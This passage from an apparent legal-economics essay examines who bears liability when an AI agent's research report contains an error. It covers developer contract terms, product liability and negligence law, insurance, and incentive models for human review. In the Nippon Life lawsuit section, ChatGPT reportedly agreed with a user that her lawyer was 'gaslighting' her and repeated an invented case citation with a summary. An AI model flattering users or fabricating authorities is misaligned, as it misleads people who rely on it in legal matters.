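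Lawyers and auditors face restrictions on limiting their liability that management consultants do not. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may not limit their liability for malpractice in advance unless the client has independent legal advice on the agreement. In the UK, a company's auditors can limit their liability for the statutory audit only through an agreement that shareholders approve, and a court can still raise the limit if it is not fair and reasonable.

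### What AI developers promise

If the advisory firm has to compensate its client, it may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make that difficult, as does OpenAI's main business agreement, published in May 2025, which works together with OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026). Both companies offer an indemnity, a promise to cover what a customer owes to someone else, but only for intellectual property claims. It would help if the agent's report infringed somebody's copyright, but not if the report gave a wrong revenue figure.

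| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No promise that output is accurate or complete | No promise that output is accurate, though the service must largely match its documentation |
| Checking | The customer must evaluate output before using or sharing it | The customer is solely responsible for evaluating accuracy |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
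| Cap on other liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

Suppose the advisory firm paid 30,000 for the agent over the past year. Even if the firm proved the developer was careless, it could normally recover at most 30,000, or 1.5% of the client's loss. Anthropic's cap expressly applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability. Both sets of terms also exclude indirect losses, so the developer could dispute even the 30,000.

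OpenAI's newer terms deal with agents directly. Customers decide what access and instructions to give an agent, are responsible for what it does on their behalf, and must provide oversight that suits the task. For its financial products, OpenAI warns that output may be inaccurate or out of date and tells users to use independent professional judgment. A firm that has agreed to these terms will struggle to argue that it expected the agent to work without supervision.

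Some of the terms could increase what the firm has to pay. OpenAI's agreement requires customers to indemnify the company against third parties' claims related to "Customer Content", a heading that covers output as well as input. If the misled client sued OpenAI directly, OpenAI might therefore ask the advisory firm to pay, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, requiring customers to cover claims about the data they put in or about use that breaks certain rules.

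Anthropic also requires customers to tell their "Users" not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. That warning makes sense from a company that offers its own customers a chatbot, but it is odd to give it to someone who has paid 200,000 for a report. The firm's best answer is probably that it checks the facts itself and issues them as its own, which works in version B but not in version C.

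An English firm may not be able to rely on the 1977 Act here. Anthropic's terms for UK customers specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin, and the Act usually does not apply to a contract governed by foreign law. These are standard terms, and a large buyer may be able to negotiate better ones.

The misled client never agreed to the developer's liability cap, so the cap does not bind it. The client could try to sue the developer in tort, but it would need a duty of care or a product liability law that covers purely financial loss.

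### Why product liability rarely helps a misled client

Product liability lets a victim claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, if the product was defective and caused a kind of harm the law covers. A client misled by an analysis has trouble meeting either condition.

American lawyers have not settled whether AI is a product. Haykel (2025) writes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that US jurisdictions have typically treated standalone software as a service, which leaves the victim to prove negligence. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, the law professor Mark Geistfeld says the question is hard because courts used to separate products from services by whether they were tangible, and rarely had to ask why that mattered. He argues that it matters because a manufacturer builds its safety decisions into a physical product, so a court can examine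 the product without examining the manufacturer's conduct. One could argue that a trained model also contains its developer's safety decisions and can be examined in the same way.

Geistfeld leads an American Law Institute project on liability for AI, with Ramakrishnan as his associate. He expects the whole project to take at least a decade, though courts may cite drafts before then.

Product liability may not cover a false statement in an agent's report, even if the agent itself is a product. In Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after trusting a book about wild mushrooms. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that product liability covered the book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished earlier cases that treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing the charts to a compass, and suggested that software that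 fails to produce its intended result might also count as a product. A research agent falls somewhere between the book and the charts, because it retrieves and calculates like an instrument but the client relies on what it writes.

The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. US product liability generally covers injury and damage to other property, and leaves purely financial loss to contract law. Unlike the mushroom eaters, who were physically injured, the client in the acquisition only overpaid.

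EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

But the directive compensates only natural persons, so a company cannot claim. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If an agent wiped files, a person could have a claim for lost family photographs, but the advisory firm would have none for its client files. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims,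 also state that information is not a product and that pure economic loss alone does not trigger liability. A claim over the acquisition would fail nearly all of these conditions.

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower. It applies to goods and electricity, so it probably does not cover most AI tools. It covers only death, personal injury and damage to property of a kind that people ordinarily use privately, and property claims must exceed £275.

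### Suing the developer for negligence

Negligence law can reach developers more easily because it isn't limited to a fixed list of products. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The outcome depends largely on what the system can do and how closely someone should have supervised it.

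That is encouraging for someone injured by a robot, but the acquisition client's loss is purely financial, so it would also have to show that the developer took on responsibility to it. A developer that sells a general model to thousands of firms, and tells them all to check the output, has hardly taken on responsibility to one customer's client. The argument would be stronger against a company that sold an agent specifically for analysing acquisition targets and advertised its accuracy to buyers.

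A pending Illinois case shows how claimants may try to avoid the problem. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she could not. Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that she uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and that ChatGPT agreed he was (Nippon Life, 2026). She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied, and then dozens of filings in a second lawsuit.

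One filing cited a 2013 federal decision called Carr v. Gateway, but the reference leads to unrelated cases. When asked about the case, ChatGPT gave the same false reference and summarised the decision. The invented citation is a small part of Nippon Life's complaint, which mainly concerns the roughly $300,000 cost of answering the filings. The company also wants $10 million in punitive damages.

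Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. It did not sue for negligence, where it would have faced Illinois's general rule against recovering purely financial loss in tort. The rule has an exception for businesses that supply information to guide others in their business dealings, but Nippon Life never relied on anything ChatGPT wrote. The acquisition client relied on the agent's figure, at least indirectly, so it would have a better argument for the exception.

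Nippon Life avoids relying on negligence, but this creates a different difficulty because its first two claims depend on what OpenAI knew or intended. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the case, arguing that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI also argues that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

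According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent these wrongs require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, and that it showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model. Nippon Life also notes that OpenAI itself called agents that broke into another company's systems "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent because it praises the model's legal work while denying that it gives legal advice. The case was still pending when he wrote on 9 October 2026.

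The judge's decision, whatever it is, will probably have little bearing on ordinary negligence in research. Claims for physical injury are a better test of a developer's duty of care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim by a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Even if he wins, a company with a purely financial loss would still have to argue that it deserves the same protection.

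### Proposals to shield developers or expose them

Legislators could shift more of the loss onto developers or away from them. Haykel describes immunity from lawsuits as a possible "carrot" for developers that accept audits and disclose how their systems work. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in the US Senate in June 2025, which would apply a version of this idea to professional work.

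Under the bill, a client could not sue a developer over an AI error that occurred while a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, was using the system to serve that client. To qualify for this immunity, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's performance and limits, along with the main instructions that govern its behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about known ways the system fails and keep that information up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct, and the professional's own liability would not change.

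The immunity would cover more than financial loss, so it could matter a great deal to a patient injured after a doctor relied on a faulty system. It would make little difference to the acquisition client, who hardly has a claim anyway. Its effect might also depend on who did the work, since a licensed accountant fits the phrase "learned professional" more easily than a strategy consultant.

The case for the bill is that professionals know their clients' circumstances and can catch errors that a developer never sees. US law uses similar reasoning for prescription drugs, where a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. But some errors come from the model itself. If an agent regularly overlooks contract amendments, the developer could fix the problem once instead of a thousand firms each paying for extra checks. Disclosure helps firms know what to check, but immunity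 gives the developer less reason to fix the model.

The bill is not law, and any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its current term ends in January 2027.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, wants developers to bear more of the loss. It has written two model bills, which have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would settle whether AI is a product or a service for the most capable AI models by declaring them products and their developers manufacturers. A court would still have to find the model defective, considering factors such as testing, safeguards and whether people could realistically control it. If the developer had not kept the required records, the court could infer that they would have counted against it.

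The bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The advisory firm might thus become liable for a defect in a model it did not build. But the bill would also cancel any promise to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act, so OpenAI could not use its contract to pass such a claim back to the firm.

The bill does not define "harm". Its findings refer to the state's economic welfare, but it leaves defects to existing product liability law, which usually excludes purely financial loss. Unless a legislature changed that, the acquisition client would probably still have no claim under it.

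The second bill clearly excludes the acquisition. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability, with no need to prove a defect, when a frontier model causes a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Only developers would be liable, not deployers. The institute compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which is somewhat persuasive for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon but not for a misread licence contract.

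### What professional indemnity insurance covers

A professional firm normally expects its insurer to pay a large claim. Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans often call errors and omissions cover, pays what a firm legally owes for mistakes in its professional work. Traditional policies rarely mention AI, and a policy that covers negligent advice will usually cover advice the firm prepared with an AI agent. With a limit of 5,000,000 and an excess of 50,000, the insurer would pay 1,950,000 of the client's 2,000,000 loss.

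The policy covers the firm's liability, not the client's loss, so the insurer pays nothing if the firm took reasonable care and isn't liable. Policies also commonly exclude promises that go beyond reasonable care, so a firm that guarantees its agent's accuracy may have to pay any claim on that guarantee itself. Many also exclude refunds of fees. A consultancy that refunds an instalment to keep a client happy, as Deloitte did, may therefore not be reimbursed by its insurer.

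Most professional indemnity policies cover claims made while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. A new exclusion can therefore remove cover for past work. Suppose the advisory firm sends the report in 2026 under a policy that does not mention AI, and the client sues in 2028. The 2028 policy applies, so if the insurer has added an AI exclusion by then, the firm may have no cover for the claim.

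Insurers have begun to write such exclusions. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and harm from advertising, so they would not affect the acquisition. For professional and management liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader clause, which excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that clause, the firm could lose its cover in versions B and C but keep it in version A. Cover in version A might also be in doubt if the analyst had used an AI summary to find the contracts.

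Solicitors in England have more protection than unregulated consultancies, which have to negotiate their cover. The solicitors' regulator sets minimum terms for their compulsory insurance and allows only certain exclusions, so an insurer cannot simply remove cover for negligent work because AI was involved.

Specialist policies may fill part of the gap. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when a system performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% when the insurer assessed it to 85% later. This cover suits a firm whose agent deteriorates after an update, but is less useful for a single expensive error like the misclassified sale, which might not lower the average. A buyer needs to check whether the policy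 covers a fall in average performance or an individual claim from a client.

Insurers that offer this cover want evidence about the system, often from their own tests or an outside audit. Ordinary professional indemnity insurers are more likely to ask what the firm uses AI for, who reviews the results, what records it keeps and what its contracts with developers say. The answers must be accurate because the UK's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give the insurer a fair presentation of the risk before buying a policy. If the business carelessly leaves out something important and the insurer would have charged more had it known, the insurer can reduce its payment on a claim in proportion to the underpaid premium.

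Suppose the firm paid a premium of 60,000 after stating that a person reviewed every AI report, and the insurer would have charged 80,000 had it known that some were sent out unread. The insurer could then pay only 75% of a claim. On a claim of 2,000,000, ignoring the excess, the firm would bear 500,000 itself. If the insurer would have refused to insure the firm, it could return the premium and pay nothing. If the firm had lied, the insurer could pay nothing and keep the premium.

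An insurer that pays the client normally takes over the firm's right to claim against others, as the insurers did when they sued the lorry driver in Lister. It gets only the rights the firm had against the developer. If the firm accepted a cap of 30,000 on the developer's liability, the insurer that paid out 1,950,000 can usually recover no more than that cap from the developer.

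## What each rule encourages a deployer to check

The advisory firm has to decide how thoroughly to review an AI agent's report before anyone knows whether it contains a serious error. Every review costs money, but most reports never lead to a claim. How much the firm checks will depend partly on how much of a client's loss it expects to pay.

### How much review is worth its cost

Economists analyse this choice with a simple model of accidents, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out. Adapted to the review of a report, it has four parts: the hours of review r, their cost c(r), the chance p(r) that an error remains, and the loss L that the error would cause. The best number of hours is the one that minimises

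c(r) + p(r)L

More review raises the first term and lowers the second. If each extra hour catches fewer errors than the one before, the sum is lowest where

c′(r) = −p′(r)L

The firm should keep reviewing until another hour of review would cost more than the expected loss it prevents.

The figures below are invented. A reviewer costs 300 an hour, and an error costs the client 2,000,000, as in the acquisition. The client's expected loss is that amount times the chance of an error.

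| Hours of review | Cost of review | Chance of an error | Client's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 30,000 | 31,500 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.8% | 16,000 | 19,000 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 40 | 12,000 | 0.45% | 9,000 | 21,000 |

Of these five options, 20 hours is the cheapest overall. Each of the first five hours prevents 10,000 of expected loss. Each hour between the tenth and the twentieth prevents 600, twice what it costs, but each hour after the twentieth prevents only 50. The firm should stop at 20 hours, even though one report in 200 will still contain an expensive error.

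The totals include only the firm and its client. In the acquisition, the seller of the company receives the 2,000,000 that the client overpays, so society loses much less than the client does. Wrong figures still do some wider damage, for example by directing money to worse businesses, but a legislator who counted everyone's gains and losses might want less review than the table suggests. The firm and the client, bargaining with full information, would still settle on 20 hours, because neither benefits from the seller's gain.

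### Negligence and strict liability can produce the same review

If the firm never had to compensate anyone, its only cost would be the review, and it would have no reason to review anything except to protect its reputation. A strictly liable firm pays for every error, so its costs are the totals in the table and it chooses 20 hours of review.

A negligence rule can lead to the same choice. Suppose courts treat 20 hours of review as reasonable care. A firm that does this spends 6,000 and owes no damages. If it stops at 10 hours, it saves 3,000 but faces expected damages of 16,000. Shavell traces this equivalence to a 1973 article by Brown.

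A court applying strict liability needs to know only the size of the loss, while a court applying negligence must also work out how much review was worthwhile and how much the firm did. If judges accept 10 hours of review as enough, firms will do 10, and the client's expected loss rises from 10,000 to 16,000. If firms can't predict what a judge will accept, they may review more than is worthwhile, because a few extra hours cost little and make a finding of carelessness less likely.

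Courts also cannot observe some kinds of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a timesheet can show that someone spent 20 hours on a report, but not whether they were concentrating. A strictly liable firm still has reason to care about concentration, and about details no judge would think to ask about, such as how it worded the agent's instructions.

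Neither rule is clearly cheaper to administer. Strict liability leads to more claims, but each is simpler because nobody has to argue about whether the deployer was careless. Shavell cites US estimates, published between 1985 and 2000, which suggest that administering the liability system cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims received. For a wrong revenue figure, strict liability would probably make each claim much cheaper, since comparing the figure with a contract takes less time than hearing experts disagree about whether the deployer reviewed it carefully enough.

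American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for research errors on their own. They reserve it for activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018) argues that courts should stop requiring the activity to be uncommon, but preparing an adviser's spreadsheet would still not be dangerous enough to qualify. A strict rule for wrong reports would more likely come from legislation or from a contract that guarantees the result.

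### When the firm expects to pay only part of the loss

So far the firm has expected to pay the client's whole loss. Often it can expect to pay less, because the contract caps its liability or because the client may never discover the error. A client that bought a disappointing company, for example, may blame the market. The next table shows the strictly liable firm's own costs, including review, if its liability is capped at 200,000, if clients discover only a quarter of errors, and if both are true.

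| Hours of review | Pays every loss in full | Cap of 200,000 | 25% discovered | Cap and 25% discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 31,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2,250 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 4,600 | 7,000 | 3,400 |
| 20 | 16,000 | 7,000 | 8,500 | 6,250 |
| 40 | 21,000 | 12,900 | 14,250 | 12,225 |

With the cap, the firm's cheapest choice falls from 20 hours of review to 5. The client's expected loss is then 30,000, of which the firm pays a tenth. If there is no cap but clients discover only a quarter of errors, the firm chooses 10 hours. With both the cap and the low discovery rate, its cheapest choice is not to review the report.

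Courts could in theory correct for undiscovered errors by increasing damages in the cases that reach them. If one error in four comes to light, Shavell's formula would multiply damages by four, to 8,000,000, and the firm would again choose 20 hours of checking. But English courts award more than the claimant's loss only in narrow circumstances, and American punitive damages usually require conduct much worse than missing a contract. Many firms also could not pay 8,000,000.

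Limited assets have the same effect as undiscovered errors. A small consultancy with assets of only 500,000 can lose at most a quarter of this claim, so its costs are those in the 25% column and it reviews for 10 hours.

Negligence seems to give a deployer with few assets a stronger reason to check than strict liability does. The small consultancy can spend 6,000 on a 20-hour review and owe no damages, which is less than the 7,000 it would expect to pay with a 10-hour review. Ramakrishnan applies this argument to AI developers that could cause a disaster larger than their assets. A strictly liable developer worth less than a trillion dollars loses everything whether the damage is one trillion or five, so it gains nothing by taking the safer course. Under negligence, the developer may escape liability by taking care.

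The argument assumes that a careless firm pays for every error in its report. Normally the client must also prove that a proper review would have found the error. In the first table, a 10-hour review leaves eight errors in every 1,000 reports and a 20-hour review leaves five, so only three of the eight are due to the missing hours. If courts could tell which three, the consultancy's expected damages at 10 hours would be 1,500. Adding the 3,000 it spends on review would bring its total to 4,500, and it would ignore the 20-hour standard.

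Shavell mentions both ways of measuring the harm and uses the simpler one, because courts often cannot know what proper care would have prevented. For research errors they often can, since it is fairly easy to judge whether someone who opened the contract would have seen the mistake. The advantage of negligence for firms with few assets may therefore be smaller here than in his model. Negligence also leaves a capped firm with a financial reason to fall short of the standard. If the firm reviews for 5 hours and accepts the risk of claims, it expects to pay 4,500, which is less than the 6,000 it would cost to meet the standard.

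### How many reports the firm sells

Liability also affects how many reports a firm produces. Suppose a report is worth 10,000 to the firm and client together, before counting review and errors. A firm that meets the 20-hour negligence standard pays 6,000 for review and produces the report. The client's expected loss brings the full cost to 16,000, so the report leaves the two of them 6,000 worse off on average. If the firm sells 1,000 such reports, about five will contain the error and clients will lose about 10,000,000, even though the firm met the standard each time.

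A strictly liable firm would face the full 16,000, so it would not offer the report. Shavell (1980) developed this distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. The choice of rule has a larger effect on the number of reports when many errors remain despite proper care. The effect could also grow as AI agents make drafting cheaper, because firms can then profit from reports that would not have justified the cost of an analyst's time.

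Ramakrishnan thinks legal scholars exaggerate this weakness of negligence. He accepts that few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route, even though the extra miles put pedestrians at risk. But releasing a dangerous AI model can itself be careless, however well the developer manages the release. Similarly, a court could find that the advisory firm should not have used an agent for a particular report. A court seems much less likely to find that the firm sold too many reports if each was properly reviewed.

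He also warns that strict liability can suppress activities that benefit people who do not pay for them, such as publishing a model that outside researchers use to study safety. This objection is serious for developers but weaker for an advisory firm, whose reports mainly benefit the clients who buy them.

### What clients can see

A well-informed client may not need legal protection, because it can add its expected loss to the price it pays, a sum Shavell calls the "full price". Skipping a 20-hour review would save the firm 6,000 but increase the client's expected loss by 70,000, so the client would pay for the review even if the firm could never be liable. The client would also turn down the report worth 10,000.

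To do this, the client must know how carefully this firm reviews its reports. If clients know only the industry average, a firm that does more review cannot charge more for it, so without liability no firm will do the extra review. Either negligence or strict liability would then bring review back to 20 hours. Clients who know the average risk would still buy the right number of reports.

The choice of rule matters when clients underestimate the risk. Suppose a client thinks errors are a fifth as common as they are. Under negligence, it expects review to cost 6,000 and errors to cost 2,000, so it buys a report worth 10,000. Under strict liability, the firm has to include the full expected loss of 10,000 in its price, so the client finds the report too expensive. The same client would refuse an accuracy guarantee, because it would add 10,000 to the price and seem to be worth only 2,000. If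 few clients buy guarantees, that is therefore weak evidence that they do not need them.

A finished report looks much the same after six minutes of checking as after 20 hours, and an AI agent writes fluently whether or not it has read the contract. A company that regularly buys businesses might still ask the right questions about review. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their care, and a client that was never told about the agent is closer to the patient.

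Third parties do not pay for the report, so they cannot protect themselves through its price. In the acquisition, the bank happens to have some protection because the client also loses from an overstated figure and will pay for some review. If the seller had commissioned the report for bidders to read, the seller would profit from the same mistake. It would have little reason to pay for 20 hours of review and might choose the adviser who asked the fewest questions. Bidders and their banks would then depend on liability, their own checks, or a reliance letter from the firm.

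### A worker with nothing to lose

An employer and an employee can agree between themselves who will bear the cost of a mistake. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) explains that how much it matters which of them a victim can sue therefore depends mainly on whether the employee can pay.

Suppose only the junior analyst is liable for a wrong report, and the analyst has 20,000 in assets. If an unreviewed report has a 4% chance of error, the analyst's expected damages are 800. The firm might have to raise the analyst's pay by 800 to make the job worth taking, but that is still less than the 1,500 cost of a five-hour review. So nobody pays for a review, although it would prevent 50,000 of expected loss. If the firm is liable instead, it has reason to pay for 20 hours of review. Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal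 Liability*, concludes more generally that enterprise liability produces greater care than individual liability in the private sector.

An AI agent has no money, which makes this argument stronger. Other parts of the economics of employment do not carry over. In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, Sykes considers an employer that cannot see how careful its employee is and so ties pay to results. This often works badly because employees who dislike risk want higher pay in return, those with little money cannot pay a large penalty, and a bonus big enough to change their behaviour may exceed what the work is worth.

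Penalties and bonuses don't influence software, so the firm has to rely on its own precautions. In Shavell's example, a company that transports hazardous waste can train its drivers before they carry it or buy a safer, double-walled tanker. Liability gives the advisory firm a reason to test the agent, give it better tools, or keep it away from work it does badly.

Sykes also argues that employers are usually better placed than employees to bear the risk of claims, partly because an employer with many workers can expect their accidents to average out. Errors by AI agents are less likely to average out. Fifty analysts will rarely make the same mistake in the same month, but if a firm uses one model for 500 reports and the model misreads a common type of licence, the claims could arrive together. The firm can still bear the risk better than software that owns nothing, but it should not assume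 that its losses will be as steady as they were with staff.

Some errors will always be too expensive to find through review. Kraakman points out that liability can still help when an employer cannot influence how carefully the work is done, because it makes the price of the work reflect the harm it causes and discourages the employer from doing too much of it. That argument also supports liability for errors that even a well-run review of an agent's work would miss.

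### Liability for the reviewer or the developer

A legislator might want to make the person who approves a report personally liable. That person probably could not pay 2,000,000 either, but might fear losing a licence or a reputation. But Kraakman notes an argument that managers who face personal liability will take excessive precautions to protect themselves, and that liability on the firm avoids this. He also reports Polinsky and Shavell's opposite concern that firms sometimes cannot punish their staff severely enough to make them careful. In such cases, Polinsky and Shavell propose fines or even prison for employees, with a matching reduction in what the firm pays.

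Personal liability could also produce token sign-offs. Suppose the firm sells ten reports a week. Reviewing each for 20 hours takes 200 hours, or five full-time reviewers. If a signature is enough to shift liability to the reviewer, the firm can employ just one, who has four hours per report, and save 48,000 a week. The reviewer may sign anyway, because they could lose their job by refusing. The client would then have a claim against someone who had too little time to review the report properly and couldn't pay for the loss.

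If the firm is strictly liable, a reviewer's signature does not protect it, because the firm pays no matter who signed. Under negligence, a court has to consider how much time the reviewer had and whether they could stop the report from going out. Personal sanctions make sense for a partner who had the time and authority but did not use them, but they mostly punish the wrong person when the reviewer is a junior with a queue of reports and a deadline.

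The developer may be able to prevent some errors more cheaply than any reviewer. Suppose its customers produce 1,000 reports a year, and it could spend 3,000,000 to cut the error rate after a 20-hour review from 0.5% to 0.25%. This would save clients 5,000,000 in the first year. Strictly liable firms would pay up to 5,000 more per report for the better agent, since they would save that much in damages. Firms liable only for negligence owe nothing for those errors, so they would pay more only if the better agent let them cut their own review. Strict liability on deployers could therefore lead the developer to improve its product, because deployers would pay more for it, even if no client could sue the developer.

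Making the developer directly liable for part of each loss can lead the firm to review too little. If the developer bore 60% and the firm 40%, the firm would expect to pay 9,400 in total with 10 hours of review and 10,000 with 20, so it would choose 10. Shavell shows that when strict liability is divided between parties who act independently, each takes too little care because each bears only part of the loss. Negligence can avoid this problem, because a party that alone falls below the standard bears the whole loss.

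### Errors the firm would rather not find

Until the client buys the company, the firm has a strong incentive to find its own mistakes because it can still correct the report. After the purchase, finding an error mainly creates a liability. Disclosing the error costs the firm 2,000,000, while staying silent has an expected cost of 500,000 if the client has a 25% chance of discovering it unaided. Professional rules may require the firm to tell the client about errors it knows of, but the firm can avoid having anything to disclose by not checking.

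Kraakman describes this problem for companies in general, drawing on work by Arlen. A company that monitors its staff prevents some wrongdoing, but it also becomes more likely to be held liable for the rest. Suppose the advisory firm reviews each report for 10 hours and could also re-examine old reports, at a cost of 500 for each new one it sells. Re-examining them would reduce the chance of an error in future reports from 0.8% to 0.6%, but it would also raise the share of errors that clients discover from 25% to 50%. Together, the firm and its clients would save 3,500 per report. But a strictly liable firm would be 2,500 worse off per report, because its expected damages would rise from 4,000 to 6,000, so it would not re-examine the old reports.

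Arlen and Kraakman add that staff may not believe a company's threat to investigate, because they can see that investigating would only increase what the company pays. The threat has no effect on an AI agent, but the people who review its work may become less careful if they expect nobody to check it again.

Ramakrishnan finds a similar problem among developers, who may avoid testing their models or disclosing the results. He thinks strict liability would make this worse in one respect. Under negligence, thorough tests and logs can help a company prove that it took care, although they may also show that it knew about a weakness. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence, so a company still has reason to keep records that improve its work, but not records that mainly show a court how careful it was.

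The effect on logs is probably weaker for research errors than for toxic chemicals or cyberattacks, where the victim may struggle to show what caused the harm. The report and the licence contract already prove that the revenue figure is wrong, so a log would add little to a strict liability claim. Logs matter more under negligence, because they may show that the reviewer spent six minutes on the report. According to work by Chu and Qian that Kraakman reviews, an employer has a strong reason to withhold such evidence when its liability depends on proof that an employee was negligent. Courts have good reason to be suspicious when a log is missing, because careful firms, unlike careless ones, would want to keep it, but that suspicion helps only clients who already know something is wrong.

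Kraakman describes three ways to offset these incentives. A legislature could stop claimants from using a company's internal audits against it, as some laws do for environmental audits. It could adjust the penalty so that a company that investigates does not pay more overall. Or it could combine strict liability for the harm with a separate penalty for failing to monitor. Protecting audits is the riskiest option for the client, who may not be able to discover the loss without them.

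Adjusting the damages would suit an advisory firm better. If a firm paid the client's loss of 2,000,000 when it reported its own error, but more than 8,000,000 when it was caught hiding one, reporting would be cheaper on average even if the chance of discovery were only 25%. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that do not hire independent evaluators. He doubts that penalties will be enough for the most dangerous AI systems and wants regulators to require investigation in advance. For research reports, a professional body could do something similar on a small scale by requiring firms to keep logs and have outsiders re-examine a few old reports each year.

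### Replacing staff with an agent

If the law treats AI agents more leniently than employees, firms have a reason unrelated to the quality of the work to replace staff with agents. This difference already seems possible in English law. A firm generally has to pay when its analyst carelessly misses a document, but may owe nothing when a well-tested and properly reviewed agent misses it.

Suppose an analyst's report costs 9,000, including review, and has a 0.3% chance of a careless error that costs the client 2,000,000. The firm expects to pay 6,000 in damages, which brings its total to 15,000. An agent's report costs 6,000 for a 20-hour review, ignoring the small cost of running the agent, and has a 0.5% chance of the same error. The expected loss of 10,000 brings the full cost to 16,000, so the analyst is the better choice. But if the firm does not have to pay for the agent's errors, its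 cost is 6,000. It would replace the analyst, save 9,000 a report, and leave the client with the expected loss of 10,000.

Companies already face a similar temptation with independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that making organisations liable for employees but not for contractors encourages them to hire contractors who cannot pay damages. It also discourages them from controlling how contractors work, even when control would best prevent harm. An AI agent is an extreme case of a worker who cannot pay. The effect on control should differ, though, because an organisation that closely directs a contractor risks becoming liable as an employer, whereas a firm that fails to direct and check its agent risks being found negligent. Lenient treatment of AI would therefore distort the choice between staff and software more than it would discourage supervision.

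Treating agents more harshly than people would distort the choice in the other direction. Suppose the analyst and the agent each have a 0.5% chance of error, but half of the analyst's errors are reasonable mistakes for which the firm owes nothing. If the firm has to pay for every error by the agent, it expects to spend 16,000 on the agent's report and 14,000 on the analyst's. It therefore keeps the analyst, even though the full cost of the analyst's report is 19,000, which is 3,000 more than the agent's.

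A court could reduce both distortions by making the firm pay for an agent's error whenever the same error would have been careless if an analyst had made it. The firm would then be liable for a forgotten letter whether an analyst or an agent forgot it, but not for either one's reasonable reading of an ambiguous contract. Firms could still replace analysts with agents that do the same work as well for less money, but they could no longer save money merely by shifting the cost of careless mistakes to their clients.

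## How well people catch errors in AI work

Rules that require human review are based on the assumption that more review leaves fewer errors. The invented figures used above to compare liability rules include the same assumption, with 20 hours of review removing seven errors in eight. In experiments, people who checked AI output usually caught a much smaller share of errors, though they had far less time.

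### Automation bias

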